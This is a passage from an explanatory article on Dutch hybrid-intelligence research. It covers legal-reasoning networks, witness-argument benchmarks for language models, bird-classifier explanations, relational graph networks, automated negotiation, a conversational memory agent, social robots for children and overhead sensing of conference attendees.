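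The reason may lie in how the researchers drew the training cases. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 cases without a duty would therefore contain about four of them, and a network could ignore imputability and still classify almost every training case correctly. When the researchers trained the same kinds of networks on 5,000 cases, enough to include nearly every possible one, the networks passed all the tests. So the networks could represent the rule, but learning it would barely have improved their accuracy on the smaller sample.

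A second experiment, which suggests a remedy, used an invented welfare benefit with six conditions, taken from a 1993 study by the British researcher Trevor Bench-Capon. Networks trained on 50,000 ordinary examples reached 99.8% accuracy overall but only 60 to 67% on tests of two particular conditions. The researchers then used the same number of examples but had each rejected applicant fail just one condition, which required knowing the rule. The simplest network now scored over 97% on both tests.

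Verheij concluded in the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023) that machines could not yet do the job by themselves and that "having humans in the loop is necessary". The study supports a more specific version of this. Its experts were useful because they knew which unusual cases to try. A clerk who merely approved the networks' decisions would see correct answers nearly every time and soon stop checking.

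### Witnesses, language models and AI judges

The same notice reports that Verheij considers large language models a game changer, but it doesn't give his reasons. His later work treats them as promising for the law but not yet reliable enough. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested seven models on puzzles about witnesses. The rule is to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. If Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying, the reader should not believe Alice. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, Alice is credible again.

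In a single chain like this, the answer is "yes" when the number of witnesses is odd and "no" when it is even. Harder puzzles attach several chains to the first witness, who is credible only if every attack on her fails. A program generates the puzzles from 474 names and 90 statements, so developers cannot simply train a model on the published answers.

On chains of up to 25 witnesses, GPT-4o answered 72% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 77%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 54%, barely better than guessing. It sometimes accepted Alice's statement because nothing confirmed Bob's accusation, although the puzzle's rule required no confirmation. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built to reason at length before answering, solved all 75 chains it received.

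"No" was the right answer to 91% of the branching puzzles, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 87%, did worse than it would have by always answering "no". The researchers gave o1-preview only puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude had got wrong. It solved 92% of these 262 puzzles, and in every mistake it believed a witness it should have rejected.

All seven models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, and o1-preview's results already showed how quickly the gap could close. The method is less dated, because researchers can make the puzzles longer as models improve, and every puzzle has one provably correct answer. But a correct "yes" or "no" does not show how a model reached it, which was also the problem in the tort study. The wording of the puzzles also removes much of what makes real testimony difficult, such as a witness who is partly right or has a motive to lie.

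Steging discussed the question for a wider audience as the guest on "Can AI Be A Judge?", the Hybrid Society episode about AI in court. The episode covered whether AI could replace a judge and whether it is the solution to miscarriages of justice. The tort study gives one reason for caution. A court owes the losing party a reason as well as a verdict, and a system can be right in 98% of cases while ignoring one of the conditions the law requires.

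### Akata and explanations that sound right

A system that explains itself might seem to solve this problem. Akata was working on such systems before the centre began. She has since moved from Tübingen to Munich, and appears to have made no public statement on hybrid intelligence beyond the centre's joint agenda.

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Lisa Anne Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and justifies the label in a sentence. It might output that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. An image classifier chooses the species, then a language network uses the image and the label to write the sentence word by word.

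The researchers trained the language network with two aims, which they combined in one quantity to minimise:

loss = relevance loss − λ × expected reward

The relevance loss is low when the sentence resembles descriptions that people wrote of similar photographs. The reward is high when a separate program can identify the species from the sentence alone, and λ here sets the balance between the two. The network learns from the reward to mention the features that set a species apart. Without it, the network might write "this is a brown bird", which is true but fits dozens of species.

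Neither aim depends on what the classifier actually used. Even if it had recognised the grebe by the water around it, the language network would still describe the neck and the eye. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues acknowledged this. They distinguished explanations that reveal how a model reached its output from those that show how the visible evidence fits that output, and aimed to produce the second kind.

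A generated explanation can also be wrong about the photograph. A network given the label "western grebe" can mention a red eye because grebes usually have one, even if the bird in the picture is facing away. In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues added a second model that checks whether each phrase matches something in the image. This catches mentions of an eye that isn't visible, but it doesn't show whether a visible eye played any part in the classifier's decision.

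*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which Akata wrote with Mateusz Pach and others, instead examines the internal activity of CLIP, a model that links images with text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researchers found that these features were more likely than CLIP's neurons to stand for a single recognisable concept. They could also change what a connected language model wrote about an image by strengthening or weakening features.

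Such an intervention is better evidence than a fluent sentence because it shows that a feature can affect the output, but it does not prove that the feature decided a particular case. A list of active features is also harder for a doctor or judge to use than a sentence with one or two causes, the kind of explanation proposed in the centre's agenda. Akata's work has moved closer to explaining what actually determines a model's output, but it has not yet combined this with the readability of her earlier systems.

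### Welling on structure, data and computing power

Welling, one of the grant's co-applicants, also appears to have said nothing in public about hybrid intelligence beyond the joint agenda. But his technical work bears directly on one of its questions, how to combine learning with explicit knowledge.

One example is a neural network for knowledge graphs, which he developed with Michael Schlichtkrull, Thomas Kipf and others in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018). It predicts links that are missing from a graph, such as a "treats" link between a drug and a disease. Each node starts as a list of numbers, h. The network then updates every node i using its neighbours j:

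new hᵢ = σ(W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣhⱼ)

The inner sum runs over the neighbours that a link of type r connects to node i, and cᵢᵣ keeps nodes with many neighbours from dominating. Each type of link has its own table of learned weights, Wᵣ, so "treats" and "causes" pass on information differently. W₀ carries over the node's own numbers, and σ is a simple function that lets the network learn more than weighted sums. After two rounds, a drug's numbers also reflect the neighbours of its neighbours. A scoring function then estimates the plausibility of each possible new link.

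People supply the facts and the types of link, and the network learns what they imply. On a standard test, it scored 29.8% higher than a simpler method that used the same scoring function without the neighbour updates. But in *You CAN Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!* (2020), Daniel Ruffinelli and colleagues trained the simpler method more carefully and got a score of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the graph network, so better training had raised the score more than the neighbour updates had.

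That result fits the view Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems because it helps within the span of a typical project. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period general methods overtake those systems.

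Welling replied a month later in a short essay, *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* (2019). He accepted much of Sutton's history but emphasized data. A system needs few built-in assumptions if it has enough examples, but human knowledge has to fill the gap when it has too few. Programs could master Go through computing power alone because the rules are a perfect model of the game, which a computer can use to generate unlimited practice games. A self-driving car has no such model of the street and will keep meeting situations missing from its data. Welling expected models of how the world produces the data to handle these situations better.

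Verheij's experiments give some support to both Sutton and Welling. The tort networks learned the whole rule once they had nearly every case, as Sutton would predict. In the welfare experiment, however, examples chosen by someone who knew the rule achieved what 50,000 ordinary examples could not. The witness puzzles support Sutton more clearly, because o1-preview solved the chains without a built-in theory of argument. Language models also weaken Welling's distinction, because they apply knowledge from vast amounts of text to tasks that have few examples.

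His argument remains strongest in fields where each new example is expensive to obtain. Welling has since moved into such a field. In 2024 he co-founded CuspAI, a company that uses AI to search for new materials, whose predicted properties must still be confirmed by laboratory experiments.

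## Negotiation, conversation and social behaviour in the work of Jonker, Vossen, Hindriks and Hung

Catholijn Jonker studies software that negotiates, and Piek Vossen builds agents that learn through conversation. Koen Hindriks works on robots that deal with people face to face, and Hayley Hung measures how people behave in groups. Their systems all have to draw conclusions about people from incomplete evidence, so it matters how often those conclusions are wrong.

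### Jonker and the hidden trade

Much of Jonker's research is on automated negotiation, in which software bargains for people or helps them bargain. She and Hindriks helped develop GENIUS, a platform for testing negotiating programs against each other.

A small example shows what such software can gain. An employer and a job applicant negotiate over salary and days of working from home. The employer gives salary a weight of 0.7 and home days 0.3, and the applicant's weights are the reverse. Each side scores an outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each issue, and its total value is:

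value = (weight of salary × score on salary) + (weight of home days × score on home days)

If they split both issues halfway, each side gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. They do better if each gives way on the issue it cares less about:

| Deal | Employer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Both issues split halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Employer gets its way on salary, applicant on home days | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Applicant gets their way on salary, employer on home days | 0.3 | 0.3 |

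To tell a good trade from a bad one, each side has to know roughly what the other cares about. In *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx, Hindriks and Jonker point out that negotiating programs usually start without this knowledge, and they survey ways to acquire it. Asking doesn't solve the problem, because people can gain by exaggerating. An applicant who pretends to care deeply about salary can demand more days working from home in return for accepting a lower one.

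Programs therefore try to estimate the weights from the offers they receive. The agent in *ChargingBoul* (2025) does this by counting what the other side's bids contain. If the applicant asks for three home days in every offer but varies the salary, home days probably matter more. But if the applicant always demands the highest salary and the most home days, the counts would be the same whether the weights were 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.5.

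Jonker's group faced a version of this problem when it tried to train a general negotiator. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024) used a neural network that learned from the value of the deals it made. The network represents a negotiation as a graph, with a node for each issue and each of its possible values. Like the graph network Welling helped develop, it passes information between connected nodes. This lets it handle negotiations with different numbers of issues, whereas a comparable earlier method worked only on one fixed problem.

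The researchers generated problems with 200 to 1,000 possible outcomes. The two sides had 40 rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed. The researchers trained the network ten times, for two million steps each, and had every trained version play 1,000 negotiations against each opponent. At first they used four simple opponents. Three lowered their demands on a fixed schedule, and the fourth made random offers and accepted any deal worth more than 0.6 to it. The network did well against all four on problems it had not been trained on.

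Renting and colleagues then added programs from the 2022 edition of an international negotiation competition to both training and testing. The network did much worse against every opponent, including the four simple ones it had previously handled well. This was probably because it received only each side's latest offer and how often each side had proposed each value, which was too little information to distinguish one kind of opponent from another. Many competition programs also make no concessions until shortly before the deadline, to get the other side to give in first. The researchers doubt that teaching a network to win this game of chicken is worth the effort.

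Language models can bargain in ordinary sentences, but they still have difficulty working out what their partner wants. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), model negotiators identified their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Their stated confidence averaged 0.537 when they were right and 0.520 when they were wrong, so a user could hardly tell from it which guesses to trust.

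Knowing the other side's priorities may not be enough either. The negotiators in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) often knew their partner's preferences fairly accurately halfway through the conversation. Yet the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone proposed and only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price. In the job example, such a negotiator might realise that the applicant wants home days and still haggle over the salary, missing the trade that gives both sides 0.7.

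### Who makes the decision?

In *What if AI has a True Purpose?*, a March 2026 podcast episode from Hybrid Society, Jonker described how she would divide work between people and AI. She wants a system to record who said what, point out gaps and contradictions, and ask people which of two conflicting statements they meant. She would leave the conclusions to them, because "it's us that have to make our own decisions about our own lives".

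She also supports regulation and human oversight. If carers used such a system with people who have dementia, she would want a human moderator who knows when to step in. She calls AI an amplifier and gives the example of an accurate record of a discussion. Such a record can help a group that is trying to solve a problem together, but in a group that is already close to a fight, people can use it to prove that someone has changed their story.

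This position fits some kinds of negotiation software better than others. A program that shows the employer and the applicant the 0.7 trade and lets them decide does what Jonker recommends. But the network in her group's 2024 study makes offers and can accept a deal itself. That may be harmless for finding a meeting time, one of the uses Bram Renting discussed on Hybrid Society in February 2026, but less so for negotiating a salary. Renting, Jonker and their co-authors acknowledge that taking people out of negotiations might lead to more self-centred behaviour, and that unequal access to good negotiating software could increase inequality.

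### Vossen and the agent that asks questions

The March podcast was mainly about an agent from Vossen's group at VU Amsterdam. Vossen, a computational linguist, partly funded the work with the grant from his Spinoza Prize, the highest Dutch award in science. In 2017 he hired four master's students for one day a week to make a Pepper robot smarter. Pepper is a humanoid robot with cameras and a chest sensor. One of the students, Selene Báez Santamaría, did her doctorate on the robot's memory and now works at the University of Zurich.

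*Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier, 2022) describes how this memory works. When Nicole says "I like reading 1984", the agent, Leolani, stores the claim that Nicole reads *1984* as a link in a knowledge graph. It also records that Nicole was the source, that she affirmed the claim instead of denying it, and that she sounded certain and positive. If someone else says that Nicole doesn't read *1984*, the graph keeps both views, each with its source.

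After each new claim, the agent searches the graph for patterns that should prompt a response. In one exchange, a person mentions that they like reading. The graph contains nothing about reading, so the agent replies that it has never heard of reading and asks whether that is something people do. The person answers that people read books. The agent adds this to the graph and asks what else people read.

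Other patterns reveal conflicts. For example, the agent may hear first that Karla lives in Paris and then that she lives in Amsterdam, when its rules allow a person only one home. It can tell the speaker about the other claim and invite a correction without deciding which claim is true.

To evaluate the agent, Báez Santamaría and colleagues had three groups of students each talk to it twice. They told the students beforehand which kinds of sentences it could understand. The six conversations lasted 45 to 83 turns and produced 14 to 27 claims each. The students gave the agent's replies an average overall rating of 2.73 out of 5. They found the replies fairly understandable (3.41) but not very interesting (2.28). No conflicting claims came up, so the evaluation didn't test the agent's ability to resolve them.

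In *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations*, Báez Santamaría, Wang and Vossen (2024) let an agent learn which questions improve its knowledge, instead of giving it fixed rules for what to ask next. They simulated the users with facts about characters from the Harry Potter books. The agent practised with eight goals, such as storing more facts or connecting them better, and learned a stable strategy for all but the three that measured completeness, diversity and correctness.

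These are the goals that matter most in the applications Báez Santamaría proposed on the podcast. She wanted an agent for diabetes patients to aim for complete knowledge and one for digital democracy to aim for diverse opinions. She also said that in experiments an agent told to seek diversity had asked different people similar questions. She may have meant other experiments, because the 2024 study did not reach that stage with its diversity goal.

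### Can such an agent hallucinate?

Both guests on Hybrid Society contrasted the agent with language models, which can produce fluent statements that have no basis. Báez Santamaría said that the agent does not generate or link information "that has not been said by someone", so any false belief it holds came from a person. Jonker said that the agent does not hallucinate.

That is true only if the agent understands what people say. The 2022 version used a grammar of just 12 rules and a small vocabulary to turn sentences into claims. The people and things it extracted from the student conversations include "great-that-i" and "yes-candy", which look like fragments of sentences it had misread. In one conversation it asked a student, "Has thomas experience touch?" The student, apparently playing along, replied "I have experience touch", and the agent added "experience-touch" to the graph as a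 thing.

A misreading can also look plausible. If a patient says "I used to take metformin" and the agent drops the "used to", the graph will hold a clear, confident claim attributed to the patient that the patient never made. This attribution makes the mistake more convincing. The agent is unlikely to ask about it, because a false claim that contradicts nothing else in the graph creates no conflict. The 2024 simulations could not measure how often this happens, because the simulated users exchanged ready-made graph data with the agent instead of sentences.

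The agent still has an advantage over a language model because each of its claims has a traceable source. A person who has the original conversation can check a claim, and developers can delete a wrong one completely. It would be more accurate to say that the agent can invent claims when it interprets what people say, but not when it answers. Researchers could measure this by showing people the claims stored under their names and counting how many they accept. They would need to repeat the test if they replaced the old grammar with a language model, which would process far more sentences but might add things that nobody had said.

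### Hindriks and robots for children

Hindriks worked on negotiation with Jonker at Delft before he moved to VU Amsterdam. His research now includes robots for schools and hospitals, where the user may be a child who cannot easily judge what a machine understands. According to the Dutch computing research magazine I/O Magazine (2023), the centre aims for robots and teachers to teach better together.

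Mike Ligthart, who studies social robots in education and healthcare, discussed this work with van Harmelen on Hybrid Society in December 2025. He explained how robots can build real connections with children through storytelling and simulated empathy, and where the ethical boundaries lie. The episode's summary gives no measurements of these connections. Children's enthusiasm at a first meeting would be weak evidence, because any new robot is exciting. A stronger test would follow children over many visits and compare teachers with and without a robot.

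Simulated empathy is ethically difficult because it works best when the child responds as if the robot cared. A child who feels understood may keep practising sums or be calmer before a medical procedure. But the child may also tell the robot things they would not tell a teacher, without knowing who can see them. An explicit memory like Leolani's would help, since parents or staff could inspect it and delete anything the robot should not keep.

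Jonker warned in the March episode against treating machines as if they were human, and mentioned that van Harmelen is "quite adamant" about not thanking a language model. Adults can choose to follow that advice, but a robot designed to seem empathetic encourages children to treat it as human, so the responsibility falls on its designers and the adults present.

### Hung and behaviour seen from above

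Hung develops models that interpret face-to-face behaviour from cameras, microphones and other sensors, according to TU Delft's *Hayley Hung*. Within the centre she has also studied how people choose whom to work with. In I/O Magazine, she compared this choice to a first date, with its "messiness of interacting social signals".

In that December 2023 interview, she said that language models affected the centre's research only partly. She added that most problems in hybrid intelligence have to be solved with little data, and that adapting to a particular social situation or knowing what to say and when "lie outside the realm of large language models". The last point was too strong as a general claim, since the models in *Mind or Message?* correctly guessed their partner's priority far more often than chance. But they were still wrong almost half the time, and a model that reads only text misses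 posture, distance and gesture.

Hung's group collects these signals. Raman, Vargas-Quiros and colleagues (2022) recorded 48 people for *ConfLab* at a networking event during a scientific conference in France in 2019. Ten cameras filmed an area of 10 by 5 metres from about 3.5 metres above. Each participant also wore a badge that measured body movement, detected nearby badges and recorded sound at a rate too low to capture most speech clearly. The researchers labelled 16 of the roughly 45 minutes recorded, marking 17 points on each body, who was speaking and who stood together.

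They then tested whether software could tell from movement alone if someone was speaking. They cut the data into 42,882 three-second windows, 29.2% of which contained speech. The best system combined body posture with the badge's motion readings and was right 77.5% of the time. A program that always answered "not speaking" would have scored 70.8%, so the gain in accuracy was small. A better measure of what the system learned is how often it ranked a window with speech above one without. It did so 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

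Some of the errors may be in the labels. The annotators used the video to judge who was speaking, and in a pilot test two of them agreed only moderately. Protecting privacy therefore made it harder both to measure the behaviour and to establish who was actually speaking.

Finding conversation groups was also difficult. The researchers counted a group as found if the software identified at least two-thirds of its members. On a scale where 1 means finding every group without false alarms, one standard method scored between 0.39 and 0.56, depending on whether it used people's heads, shoulders or hips to judge which way they were facing. These results may be good enough to study general patterns at an event, but they are too weak to support a judgement about one person.

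Hiding faces does not make people anonymous, because someone who knows who attended may recognise a person by their clothes, build or way of moving. The organisers also photographed each participant's face with their badge number to match the recordings to the right person.

Raman, Hung and their co-authors reply that they reduced the risk at each stage. They filmed from overhead to avoid recording faces. Four other cameras at the corners did record faces, and the group withheld those videos on the advice of Delft's ethics committee. All participants consented, and only academic researchers who accept a licence can use the data. The participants were researchers in the field, so they also experienced what it is like to share such data. The group accepts that others could still use the data to develop methods for surveillance or profiling.

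Hung applied a similar standard to language models in I/O Magazine, where she worried about the origin of their training data and said that "not enough attention has been paid to the ethical side of data collection". Her group's safeguards address that concern well for one voluntary event, but they offer less protection if the technology spreads, because a licence on the data does not prevent an employer from making its own recordings. The badge is an improved version of one designed for offices, and an employee who is handed one by a manager is less free to refuse than a researcher who volunteers at a conference.
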